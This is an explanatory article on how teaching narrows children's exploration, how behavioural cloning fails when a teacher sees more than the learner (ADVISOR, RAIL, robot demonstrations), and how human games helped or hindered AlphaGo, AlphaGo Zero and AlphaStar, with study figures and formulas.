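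The second experiment tested this with 64 children and the same toy. In one condition, the experimenter taught the child directly. In two others, the experimenter moved to a table about two metres away and gave the lesson to either another child of about the same age or the participant's parent. In the last condition, the experimenter stood at that distance, said, "I like to make my toy squeak", and did so twice without addressing anyone.

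Children who overheard another child's lesson behaved much like those who were taught directly. On average, they tried 3.94 kinds of action and found 0.75 other functions, compared with 3.13 and 0.50 for children taught directly. Children whose parent got the lesson tried 5.31 kinds of action and found 1.31 other functions. Those who watched the experimenter squeak the toy for fun tried 5.13 and found 1.00, so seeing an adult use the toy on purpose was not enough to narrow exploration. Total playing time did not differ significantly in this experiment.

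Bonawitz and colleagues admit that the children may have paid less attention to their own parent than to an unfamiliar child. They point out that the children learned to make the squeak equally well in both conditions. This partly addresses the concern, but a squeak is hard to miss, and a child could notice it while ignoring most of what the experimenter was telling a parent. It is also unclear whether the children thought a parent knew more or less about toys than they did.

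### Testing the effect again

Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration*, repeated the first experiment with 77 two-year-olds in the United States. They used a felt pyramid that could beep or buzz and had flaps hiding a mirror and an embroidered duck. After a lesson about the beep, the children spent 66% of their playing time on it, compared with 48% after an interrupted lesson and 47% after an apparent accident. They also tried fewer kinds of action than the other groups. (Of the 18 children who saw no demonstration, only two found the beep, which is a reminder that a lesson can be useful even if it discourages exploration.)

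Children may pick up this response at preschool, where adults teach them and reward them for repeating what they have learned. Shneidman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 30 children in a large American city and 36 from Yucatec Mayan villages in Mexico, where people expect young children to learn mainly by watching adults at work. Almost none of the children had been to preschool. The experimenter either taught the children how to make the toy beep or absent-mindedly made it beep during a phone call.

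In both places, the lesson led children to try fewer kinds of action, 2.9 against 5.5 for the American children and 4.2 against 5.4 for the Mayan children, and the two effects did not differ significantly. Experience may still play a part, because the older Mayan children in the taught group spent 85% of their time on the beep and the younger ones 49%. That comparison involves just 17 children, and Shneidman and colleagues call it preliminary.

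They also point out that a child who plays only with the beeper doesn't necessarily believe that the toy does nothing else. The child might think that pressing the beeper is the most enjoyable way to play, or the only proper one. The model works equally well for any of these beliefs, since in each case the child assumes that the teacher would have mentioned anything else that mattered. A narrower range of actions is therefore only indirect evidence of how many functions the child thinks the toy has.

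A larger Hungarian study, *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (Zsoldos and Király, 2025), tested 148 preschoolers with a new toy that squeaked, lit up, sent a ladybird up a tube and had a periscope with a turtle at the end. For some children, an experimenter demonstrated one of the functions and either said, "This is how this toy can be played with!" or broke off to deal with something else. Others played until they found a function themselves. The experimenter then briefly took the toy away and said either "Super! This is how this toy can be played with!" or just "Super." Each of these four groups had 32 children, and another 20 children played with no demonstration or comment.

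| Introduction | Playing time | Kinds of action | Share of time on the first function | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration with a lesson | 309 s | 4.44 | 52% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted demonstration | 284 s | 6.16 | 29% | 1.34 |
| Own discovery, then a lesson | 282 s | 5.75 | 53% | 1.09 |
| Own discovery, then "Super" | 309 s | 6.09 | 43% | 1.03 |

The taught children again tried fewer kinds of action than the other groups (p = 0.006), and they spent more of their time on the demonstrated function than children who saw no demonstration. Total playing time did not differ, nor had it among the two-year-olds or in Bonawitz and colleagues' second experiment. The shorter play in their first experiment therefore looks like the exception, and children can evidently play just as long with one function as with several.

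It is less clear whether the result for the other functions replicated. Zsoldos and Király made two planned comparisons for each measure, so they needed a p-value below 0.025. Comparing the number of functions found by the taught children with the number found by the other three groups gave p = 0.044, so on a strict reading this part of the original result did not replicate.

But the planned comparison combined the interrupted group with the two groups who found a function themselves, and the original experiment had no such groups. The taught children found 0.72 functions on average and the interrupted children found 1.34, almost the same as the 0.72 and 1.30 in the original 2011 experiment, though such a close match with a different toy must be partly luck. In a follow-up test, the taught children found significantly fewer functions than the interrupted children (p = 0.007). They also found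 significantly fewer than the children who saw no demonstration.

Those two analyses also took account of the children's ages, which the planned comparison did not. Older children found more functions in the Hungarian study. In *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play*, Colantonio, Bass and colleagues (2025) also found that older children moved more readily between the parts of online toys and remembered more about how the toys worked. Differences in age can therefore hide part of the effect of a lesson. Zsoldos and Király suggest another reason. They counted a function only if the child got it to work, so a half-hearted pull on the rope did not count. Overall, the finding that children who are shown one function try a narrower range of actions replicated clearly, and the finding that they discover fewer functions probably did too.

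### A lesson after the child's own discovery

Zsoldos and Király mainly wanted to know whether a lesson narrows exploration when the child has already found the function. Children who heard "This is how this toy can be played with!" after discovering a function themselves spent 53% of their time on that function, as much as the taught children. However, they did not differ significantly from children who played without any comment in how many actions they tried or how many functions they found. Zsoldos and Király conclude that teaching and exploration complement each other.

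This fits the model better than the title of their paper suggests. The experimenter did not choose which function the child would find, so finding it first gave the child no evidence about the rest of the toy. The praise could make that function seem important without implying that the toy had no others.

The evidence that praise does not reduce exploration is weaker than the evidence that a taught demonstration does. Praised children tried an estimated 0.8 fewer kinds of action than children who heard no comment, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 fewer to 0.7 more. The estimate for the taught children was 2.4 fewer, so the data cannot rule out that praise narrows the range of actions nearly as much. When Zsoldos and Király pooled the groups, children who heard the lesson sentence tried fewer kinds of action whether or not they had seen a demonstration. The researchers also replaced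 ten children who would not explore or could not find any function on their own, so all the children who remained in the two discovery groups had shown that they could explore.

Bonawitz and colleagues recommend letting a child investigate before giving a lesson, particularly when the teacher knows little or the subject is largely unexplored. Even a teacher who knows all four functions of a toy can't know what else a child might discover. Zsoldos and Király report that earlier research found open-ended questions can convey a teacher's point without discouraging further exploration. A teacher could also say that there is more to find. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* (Burdett, Dean and Ronfard, 2017) argues that people routinely use such signals to tell learners whether to copy something exactly or feel free to change it.

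### Children who have caught a teacher leaving things out

The experimenters in these studies were, in a sense, misleading the children, because they knew all the toy's functions and implied that there was only one. In 2014, Hyowon Gweon, Laura Schulz and others tested what happens when children can tell that a teacher is doing this, as MIT News' *The whole truth* describes. Children aged six and seven first explored a toy until they knew everything it did. Some had a toy with a wind-up mechanism, lights, a spinning globe and music, while others had one that looked nearly the same but had only the wind-up mechanism. A teacher puppet then showed the wind-up mechanism to a pupil puppet, and the children rated the teacher's helpfulness from 1 to 20.

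The demonstration was the same in both cases, but children who knew about the three missing functions gave the teacher much lower ratings. In a second experiment, the teacher then showed one of the four functions of another toy. This time the children had not explored the toy beforehand. Those who had noticed the teacher leaving out functions of the earlier toy explored the new one more thoroughly than those whose teacher had shown everything. They also spent significantly less of the first 30 seconds on the function the teacher had just shown, a squeaker, according to Pacific Standard's *6-Year-Olds Know When You're Making Sins of Omission*.

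These children had reason to think the teacher might show only one function regardless of how many the toy had. In the worked example, if they thought there was a 50% chance of this, they would assign a probability of 0.4 to a second function, instead of 0.25.

Comparing these two groups doesn't rule out another explanation, though. A child who has just played with a four-function toy may expect the next toy to have several functions too, whoever presents it. To separate the two explanations, we have to compare the misled children with others who had the same four-function toy and a teacher who demonstrated all four functions.

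### Blaming the teacher and exploring the toy

Children can draw conclusions from what a lesson leaves out long before they rate a teacher lower for the omission. Two-year-olds narrow their exploration after a lesson. In *Order Matters*, Gweon and Asaba (2017) showed older children one teacher who demonstrated everything a toy did and another who left out three functions. Four- and five-year-olds rated the less informative teacher lower only if they had seen the complete lesson first, while six- and seven-year-olds did so in either order.

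Gweon and Asaba suggest that younger children find it hard to think of what the teacher could have shown instead. Similarly, a five-year-old may accept "the boy ate some of the cookies" when he ate all of them, but is more likely to object after hearing "all" used properly. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* (2026) notes that several theories of communication hold that listeners expect speakers to say enough, so a teacher who shows too little violates a very general expectation.

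Children sometimes prefer a teacher who shows less. Bass, Bonawitz and Gweon (2017), in *Didn't know, or didn't show?*, cite an experiment with a toy that had 20 buttons, only three of which worked. When the pupil already expected most buttons to do nothing, children preferred a teacher who pressed just the three working ones to one who pressed all 20.

In their own experiment, Bass and colleagues tested whether preschoolers excuse a teacher for leaving out functions she doesn't know about. The children learned all four functions of a toy and then watched videos in which a woman explored it until a pupil walked in and asked how it worked. In one video, she showed the pupil a beep, which was the only function she had found. In another, she showed only the beep even though she had found all four functions. Each child first saw a teacher who found and showed all four, because Gweon and Asaba's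 results suggested that children this young would need the comparison.

On a scale from 0 to 20, the children gave an average rating of 11.5 to the teacher who knew only the beep and 7.8 to the one who held back three functions. A teacher who knew everything and showed two of the duller functions got 11.9, so not knowing the other functions raised a teacher's rating about as much as demonstrating one more. Whether the two functions were songs or noises made no difference, although other children had rated the songs as much cooler.

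*Not by number alone* (2015), an earlier study of adults, modelled these judgements in terms of how carefully a teacher chose the demonstrations, given what the teacher knew. The adults in that study did take the value of the functions into account, but Bass and colleagues mention that an adult version of their own experiment was so far showing the same pattern as the children's.

The analysis included only 24 of the 34 children who took part. Seven of the ten left out had placed the teachers on the scale in order of appearance, from best to worst. The children had picture cards showing what each teacher had found and what she had shown, so some may have compared the two pictures without thinking much about what the teacher knew.

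A low rating for the teacher and wider exploration by the child should not always go together. The rating depends on whether the teacher could have done better, while exploration depends on what the child believes about the toy. In the worked example, a beginner who doesn't know about the light and an expert who can't be bothered to show it both demonstrate only the squeak, whatever else the toy can do. The child should therefore believe the same thing about the toy after either lesson and has the same reason to keep exploring, even though only the expert deserves a low rating.

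Bass and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether children do this, because the children already knew everything the toy did and had nothing left to find. The best evidence comes from the 2011 experiment, in which children explored widely after a seemingly naive adult pretended to find a function by accident, though nobody asked them what they thought of her as a teacher. It is also unclear whether four-year-olds who have noticed a teacher leaving things out would explore the next toy more. The children who did so in the 2014 study were at least six, an age at which children also rate such a teacher lower without having seen a better one.

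## A learner that copies a teacher who sees more than it does

A child who watches an adult demonstrate one function of a toy can consider what the adult knew. Behavioural cloning copies the teacher's actions without considering what the teacher knew, so it can fail when the teacher acts on something the learner cannot see, even if the teacher makes no mistakes.

Suppose a learner faces four closed doors. The learner earns 10 points for opening the one that hides a prize and loses 10 for opening any other. The prize moves at random between rounds. A sign on the wall shows which door is right, but the learner loses 1 point for walking over to read it. The teacher already knows where the prize is, so the teacher opens the right door without reading the sign and earns 10 points each round.

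To the learner, every round looks the same at the start, and the teacher opens each door equally often. The most faithful copy it can manage is to open a door at random, which earns an average of

$$\tfrac14\times 10-\tfrac34\times 10=-5$$

points. Standing still would earn 0, and reading the sign first would earn 9.

The *imitation gap* is the loss a learner suffers by copying a teacher who acts on information the learner cannot see. It is smaller than the full difference between their scores. The copier earns 15 points less than the teacher, but it would lose 1 of those points even without copying, because it would have to look for information the teacher already has. The imitation gap is the other 14 points.

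### Why the best copy is an average

Let $s$ be the full situation, which the teacher sees, and $o$ the part of it that the learner sees. The teacher takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_T(a\mid s)$ and the learner with probability $\pi(a\mid o)$. Behavioural cloning usually penalises the learner for giving a low probability to the action the teacher took. Over all the situations that look like $o$, the average penalty is

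$$-\sum_s P(s\mid o)\sum_a \pi_T(a\mid s)\,\log\pi(a\mid o)$$

The learner's probabilities are the same for every $s$ in this sum, because it cannot tell these situations apart. We can therefore add up the teacher's behaviour first:

$$-\sum_a \bar\pi(a\mid o)\,\log\pi(a\mid o),\qquad \bar\pi(a\mid o)=\sum_s P(s\mid o)\,\pi_T(a\mid s)$$

Gibbs' inequality implies that this penalty is smallest when $\pi=\bar\pi$, so the best copy is the average of the teacher's actions over all the situations the learner cannot distinguish. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* and called it policy averaging. In front of the four doors, the average is 25% for each door, and the penalty is at least $\log 4$, or about 1.39.

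The average of the teacher's actions gives no probability to an action the teacher never takes. The teacher never reads the sign, so the learner has no example of reading it, even though doing so would let it follow the teacher perfectly. Reinforcement learning can fix this later only if the learner happens to try reading the sign, which copying has trained it not to do.

Copying can also fail when the learner has no way to find out what the teacher knows. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) gives an example with two doors, each equally likely to be the right one. The reward is 2 for choosing the left door when it is right, 1 for choosing the right-hand door when it is right, and 0 for a wrong choice. A learner that copies a teacher who knows the answer picks each door half the time and gets an average reward of 0.75, while a learner that always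 picks the left door averages 1. The demonstrations show the correct choices but not their rewards.

### Weighting imitation and reward situation by situation

Weihs and colleagues built several tasks around this problem. In Poisoned Doors, one of four doors always gives 1 point but only opens with a fixed ten-digit code, where each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Of the other three doors, one gives 2 points and two take away 2, and their positions change at random. The teacher knows which door gives 2 points and opens it. A learner that copies the teacher can't see which door that is, so it guesses among the three and loses 0.67 points on average, when it could have learned the code and gained 1.

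In other tasks, the learner has to cross a dark grid with walls or deadly lava. It can turn on a light, which stays on in one version and lasts a single step in the other, "faulty" version. The teacher is a program that computes the shortest path from a complete map, so it doesn't need the light and never turns it on.

The researchers' method, ADVISOR, trains a second copier alongside the learner. This auxiliary copier only imitates, and it sees only what the learner sees, so its errors indicate where imitation cannot work. The learner's training loss in each situation is

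$$w\,L_{\text{imitation}}+(1-w)\,L_{\text{reward}},\qquad w=e^{-\alpha d}$$

where $d$ measures how far the auxiliary copier's action probabilities are from the teacher's, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weight on imitation falls. In front of the four doors, $d$ is $\log 4$. With $\alpha=4$, one of the values that Weihs and colleagues tried, $w$ is 1/256, so the learner learns almost entirely from reward. Once it has read the sign, the auxiliary copier can predict the teacher, $d$ is close to 0, and the learner imitates.

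The table shows the expected reward of the best of ten randomly chosen settings for each method. The two imitation columns give the best variant on each task, and the last column gives the basic version of ADVISOR.

| Task | Reward only | Imitation only | Imitation, then reward | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned Doors | 0 | −0.59 | −0.17 | 1 |
| Lava, lit | 0 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| Lava, switch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
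| Lava, faulty switch | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| Walls, lit | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Walls, switch | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Walls, faulty switch | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Imitation did very well with the lights on but almost completely failed in the dark, and reinforcement learning afterwards did not fix this. ADVISOR's perfect score on Poisoned Doors probably reflects both imitation and reinforcement learning. Reward led the learner to the locked door, where it could get the code from the teacher. A version of ADVISOR that had only recordings of the teacher scored 0, which fits this explanation because the recordings never show the locked door.

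When Weihs and colleagues started ADVISOR with pure imitation, it scored lower on Poisoned Doors and 0.15 or less on every task with a switch. Changing the weights later did not undo what the learner had copied at the start.

The basic version of ADVISOR did much worse than imitation on the lit grids, where another variant matched or beat the other methods. In the lit lava task, ordinary copiers that chose their own steps during training also did badly, probably because they kept dying before they saw much of the route. Weihs and colleagues' main comparison reports the best of four ADVISOR variants on each task, and no single variant was best on every task. An engineer using ADVISOR therefore still needs some idea of whether a gap exists.

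In photorealistic simulated buildings, the differences were smaller. ADVISOR reached a given location in 88.2% of attempts, against 79.0% for reward alone and 76.7% for imitation. When the task was to find a type of object, reward alone succeeded slightly more often than ADVISOR (31.6% against 29.9%), and imitation succeeded in 13.6% of attempts. Both tests included a fixed mixture of imitation and reward, but neither included imitation followed by reward.

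### Human operators who can see the room

Most of these teachers were programs with access to a map. A person who steers a robot while standing in the same room creates the same gap, because they see the room with their own eyes and the recording contains only the robot's camera images. If two recordings start with the same image and the person reaches left in one and right in the other, the robot can only learn the average of the two movements.

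*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), by the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, reports an experiment much like the four doors. A two-armed robot had to use its nearer hand to pick up a block outside its initial view. The team trained it on three sets of demonstrations and ran 30 trials with each.

| What the operator did | Correct hand | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the block directly and reached for it | 50% | 33% |
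| Saw only the robot's view, but knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
| Made the robot lean over and look, then chose a hand | 100% | 60% |

Restricting the operator's view made little difference when the operator already knew the answer. The robot learned to choose correctly only from demonstrations in which the operator looked before choosing.

Small wheeled robots that push boxes into a hole show a similar effect. In *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations*, Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues (2026) first let an operator watch the whole arena while steering one robot, then allowed only the live image from that robot's camera. Every policy they tested worked substantially better with the camera-only demonstrations, even though an operator with a narrower view may steer less efficiently. Each result is an average of just three runs, but the direction was consistent.

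### More demonstrations and more memory

The derivation of the average already assumes the learner knows the teacher's behaviour exactly, and even unlimited demonstrations could provide no more than that. In ten thousand more rounds at the four doors, the learner would only confirm that each door is right a quarter of the time.

*Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) quantifies this limit for programs that choose which measurement to take next. The largest share of the teacher's actions that a learner can match is the probability of the teacher's most common action for each observation, averaged over all the observations the learner might see. For the four doors, this is 25%, whatever network or training method the learner uses. An engineer can estimate the limit by grouping similar observations and checking how often the teacher took the same action within each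 group.

Real learners have finite data, so more demonstrations can still reduce other errors. When Matsumoto and colleagues tripled the data from the operator who saw the whole arena, a policy trained among stationary robots performed better in crowds, but one trained among moving robots improved little.

Memory helps only if the learner has already seen the missing information. Weihs and colleagues describe a learner in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end, but the learner can see the goal only from close by. Suppose each end is 10 steps away and the learner can see one step ahead. A sensible learner walks to one end and turns back if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. The copier moves left or right at random until it sees an end, which takes 81 steps on average, and it reaches the goal after an average of 91 steps in total. Remembering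 its earlier steps doesn't help, because none of them showed where the goal was. The learners in the dark grids also had a memory, and copying still failed.

*PAST* (2026) gives an extreme case from research on language models. A student writes a string of random bits and passes only if all the bits are the same. Its teacher sees the last bit of the student's finished string and repeats it at every position, so the teacher always passes. The student cannot know the last bit before writing it, so from its position the teacher's choices average out to 50% for 0 and 50% for 1. The student already chooses bits this way, so copying the teacher changes nothing. With ten bits, the student still passes once in 512 attempts on average, although it could pass every time by repeating its own first bit. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that copying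 leads to the average of the teacher's choices for language models whose teacher sees a reference solution.

### When copying is good enough

In many tasks the learner can work out most of what the teacher sees. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, analyse a learner whose observation identifies the true state with probability at least $1-\delta$ and may otherwise be misleading. If the world itself is predictable, the learner's observations add up, and it can soon keep track of where it is. With unlimited data and a teacher who advises on situations the learner reaches, a copier that remembers the last $L$ observations falls short of the teacher by at most

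$$O(\delta)+2H\sqrt{S}\,(8\delta)^{L/2}$$

on a scale where the total reward is at most 1. Here $H$ is the number of steps and $S$ the number of possible states. With $\delta=0.01$ and 100 steps and states, the second term drops below 0.01 when the learner remembers ten observations. The first term remains, because the learner starts out with little to go on.

If the world changes at random, old observations go out of date. Song and colleagues construct a case in which the state is redrawn at every step, so memory is useless and the mismatch with the teacher grows with $\delta H$ until it reaches a constant level. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it looks for the action with the highest reward given what the learner sees and does not have to match the teacher.

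Song and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walker, dog and humanoid support this distinction. Without random disturbances, a copier did at least as well as reinforcement learning on all three and learned faster. The copier used DAgger, in which the teacher labels the situations the learner itself gets into. As the researchers added noise to the motors of the dog and the humanoid, reinforcement learning began to outperform the copier. A longer memory did not help the copier but sometimes helped reinforcement learning.

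They also found that the best teacher for a noisy task could be one trained with even more noise. Such a teacher probably varies its actions less between similar situations, so a learner that can't tell those situations apart loses less. The benefit was large for the humanoid, modest for the dog, and absent without noise. None of these results covers tasks like the four doors, where the learner has to go and find the missing information.

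### Teachers who stay within the learner's reach

If the teacher is a program, engineers can train it to behave in ways the learner can copy. Li and colleagues train the two together. In each round, the teacher improves a little through reinforcement learning, the learner copies it, and they reset the teacher to the learner's policy. In their two-door example, both start by choosing each door half the time. The teacher's update shifts it towards whichever door is correct, but the shift to the left is about twice as large because the reward is too. The learner copies the teacher's average behaviour, which leans slightly left, and after many rounds it always goes left. Li and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the learner's updates are equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning. In practice, they let the teacher stay slightly ahead of the learner.

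*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) instead removes the extra information before the teacher can use it. The learner can copy the teacher perfectly if the teacher's action probabilities depend only on what the learner can also see. RAIL trains a network to convert the teacher's and learner's views of the same situation into nearly identical codes, which favours information present in both views. The teacher learns from reward using only these codes, and the learner then runs the same policy on codes from its own view.

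The researchers tested this on several simulated tasks. In Corners, only the teacher knows which corner of a grid is the goal. In TunnelVision, the teacher sees obstacles on all sides, while the learner sees only the three squares in front and has to turn to look around. CollectHealth has much richer observations. The table gives the learner's success rate.

| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
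|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% |
| Teacher penalised for actions the learner can't match | 37% | 74% | 49% |
| Reinforcement learning from the learner's own view | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% |

In Corners, behavioural cloning succeeded about as often as guessing one of the four corners would. A learner can visit the corners in turn in at most 28 of its 60 allowed moves, and reinforcement learning found a strategy that always worked. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the learners the same information as the teacher, all the imitation methods matched or came close to the teacher, so the missing information very probably caused their failures.

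The reward must not influence how RAIL builds its codes. When it did in Corners, the teacher still succeeded every time, but the learner's success rate fell to 28% because the hidden goal had leaked back into the codes. RAIL also needs paired views of the same situations, and it does not guarantee that all the hidden information is removed. *DualOPSD* (2026) lists several recent methods that adapt a language model's teacher during training, including one that adjusts how much of the solution the teacher sees.

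Engineers cannot retrain a human teacher in this way, but they can hide information from one. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025), researchers concealed the shape of the hole from people using a robot to insert pegs, and part of the view from people playing a maze game. These experts explored more, and policies cloned from them did better on tasks absent from their training. The right amount to hide depends on the task. Experts who see too much have no reason to explore, while those who see too little search almost at random and leave the learner little worth copying.

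## Go and StarCraft programs trained with and without human games

In Go, both players see the whole board, so a program that copies human players faces no imitation gap. It can still adopt their sense of which moves are worth considering. Between 2015 and 2019, the AI company DeepMind built a series of game-playing programs that make it possible to see how adopting that sense helps and hurts a program. Most of them started from recorded human games, but AlphaGo Zero started from the rules alone.

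### Human moves as a guide for search

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a typical position has about 250 legal moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at the full game without a handicap. Its developers first trained a neural network to predict human moves, using nearly 30 million positions from 160,000 online games between strong players. On new positions, the network picked the human's move 57% of the time.

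A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself and learned from the results. After a day of training, it won more than 80% of its games against the original. The researchers also trained a *value network* to estimate who would win from any position, using games that the improved copy played against itself.

To choose a move, AlphaGo runs many simulations that look ahead from the current position, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. In each position $s$ along the way, the simulation follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

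$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average result of the simulations that have tried this move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. $N(s,a)$ is the number of those simulations, and the sum counts the simulations for all moves in the position. The *prior* $P$ comes from the network that imitates people and reflects how likely they are to play the move. The second term is an exploration bonus, and the constant $c$ was 5 in AlphaGo.

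Suppose 10,000 simulations have passed through a position, so the square root of the count is 100. An untried move with a prior of 0.3 would have a bonus of 150, which no difference in $Q$ could outweigh, so the search would try it almost at once. An untried move with a prior of 0.0001 would have a bonus of only 0.05.

Now suppose the search has used nearly all its simulations on the first move and is winning 60% of them, which makes $Q$ equal to 0.2. That move's bonus has shrunk to 0.015, for a total of 0.215. If the search treats an untried move as having an even chance of winning, with a $Q$ of 0, the second move's total is 0.05. Its bonus grows slowly with more simulations, and the search first tries the second move after about 166,000 of them.

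A fast computer can run that many simulations from the current position. But positions several moves ahead each receive only a small share of them, so the search hardly ever tries a very unlikely move there. Although it can try any legal move, it mostly examines moves that a person might play. Once it has tried a move many times, its evaluation of that move depends almost entirely on the results rather than the prior.

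AlphaGo played better with priors from the network that only imitated people than with priors from the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose a diverse range of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Their explanation fits the formula, because if a network puts 99% of its probability on one move, the search is unlikely to check the others. The explanation is still a guess, since they report no experiment that tests it.

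For judging positions, however, a value network based on the stronger self-play network worked better than one based on the network that imitated human moves. AlphaGo therefore relied on human games to choose which moves to explore and on self-play to evaluate the resulting positions.

### Move 37

A later version with larger networks beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one in March 2016. Its move 37 in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone. Players learn from a young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played this one on the fifth.

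*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) reproduces an interview in which David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, recalls that the move shocked Go players so much that they wondered whether the person placing the program's stones had made a mistake. Silver credits the move with winning the game and says that players now consider it reasonable.

This program still got its priors from human games. If its network rated the move as unlikely as the spectators did, the move's bonus would have been small. In that case, the search must have run enough simulations to reach the move anyway, and the value network, which was trained on self-play, must have rated the positions that followed highly. A human prior can delay the search from trying an unusual move without ruling it out. But one success doesn't show how many other good moves the search never reached.

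### AlphaGo Zero learns from its own search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without human games. It started with random play and used a single network for both the priors and the estimate of who would win. Before each move in its games against itself, it ran 1,600 simulations using nearly the same formula as before. The researchers then trained the network to predict how the search had divided its simulations among the moves and who won the game.

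This works because a search usually finds better moves than the network that guides it. The network learns from the search, and the improved network makes the next search stronger. AlphaGo Zero's teacher was this search, which was usually a little stronger than the network alone and was guided only by what the network had learned from self-play.

Such a learner could easily settle into its own habits, so the researchers added noise to the priors at the start of each search during training:

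$$P(s,a)=0.75\,p_a+0.25\,\eta_a$$

where $p_a$ is the network's probability for the move and the $\eta_a$ are random numbers that add up to 1. In each search, a few moves get most of the noise. If a move with a probability of 0.0001 happens to draw a noise value of 0.1, its prior rises to about 0.025, which is 250 times as high. The search soon tries it and can still reject it if it turns out badly.

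After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games, beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. However, it also had a better network design, so the score is weak evidence about the effect of human games. When the researchers tested two of the design changes separately, each added about 600 points to the older program's rating, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

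AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. It had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. This match still doesn't isolate the effect of human games, because AlphaGo Master also used hand-designed descriptions of the board, and the two programs may have trained for different lengths of time.

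For a more direct comparison, the researchers also trained a network of the same design only to predict human moves. They used it to guide the same kind of search and tested it against the self-play networks on professional games.

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
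| Self-play, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-play program did, and at first it also played better, but the self-play program overtook it within 24 hours. (According to the article's text, the human-trained network was also better at predicting winners, but the reported errors are lower for the self-play program.) Predicting people's moves is evidently a different skill from beating them, since training a network only to predict does not reward it for choosing a good move that the person missed.

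The human-trained network had no self-play training, so its defeat shows a limit of imitation alone, but doesn't show that a program should avoid starting with human games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, describes self-play as faster than pretraining on grandmasters' games. In this experiment, self-play was slower for the first few hours and faster after that.

### Corner patterns that came and went

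Three hours into training, AlphaGo Zero was greedily capturing stones, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of territory, influence and which groups of stones can survive. It also discovered *joseki*, the standard corner sequences that people have worked out. Silver and colleagues document when five of them first appeared, including the knight's move pincer and the small avalanche.

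At 47 hours of training, the corner sequence the program played most often was the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also play, but it later preferred a new variation. In an interview reproduced by Dharna and colleagues, Silver says that the program eventually found all the human joseki (standard corner sequences) and then replaced some of them, such as the knight's move pincer, with its own. Top players now study these new sequences.

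A program trained without human games rediscovered these patterns, which is evidence that much of human Go tradition is more than habit. The patterns it discarded were good enough to use until it learned better ones.

Human knowledge of ladders would have saved AlphaGo Zero time. A ladder is a long series of forced moves that can run across the whole board and ends in a capture or an escape. Ladders are among the first things people learn in Go, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. The 2016 AlphaGo did not have to learn them, because its designers had written a program that worked out the result of each ladder and fed it to the network.

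### StarCraft without human games

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight on a map they can only partly see. In 2019, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues described a program called AlphaStar in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. At each step, AlphaStar chose from about $10^{26}$ possible actions, and a ten-minute game took thousands of actions.

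They use an example to explain why exploring is difficult. Suppose a program has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly and lose more often, so reinforcement learning steers it back to ground units. To discover that aircraft are useful, it would have to build and fly them skilfully in the same game, which means getting a long series of actions right by chance. The fishing robot had a similar problem with the difficult half of the water, where its first attempts brought no visible progress.

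AlphaStar used human games in three ways. The researchers first trained it to imitate players in 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, they penalized it whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the network trained only to imitate. Finally, they drew strategies at random from human games and sometimes rewarded the program for following them. Each strategy included the first 20 buildings and units the player had made.

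The penalty kept the program's exploration diverse. Without it, a program that is winning with ground units can stop building aircraft altogether and will then never learn to use them. Because the penalty discourages giving up aircraft, the program still builds them in some games and can get better at using them.

Vinyals and colleagues tested these uses in a simplified setting, with one map, one match-up and less training. The last two rows of the table add to the row above them.

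| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| With the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| With rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

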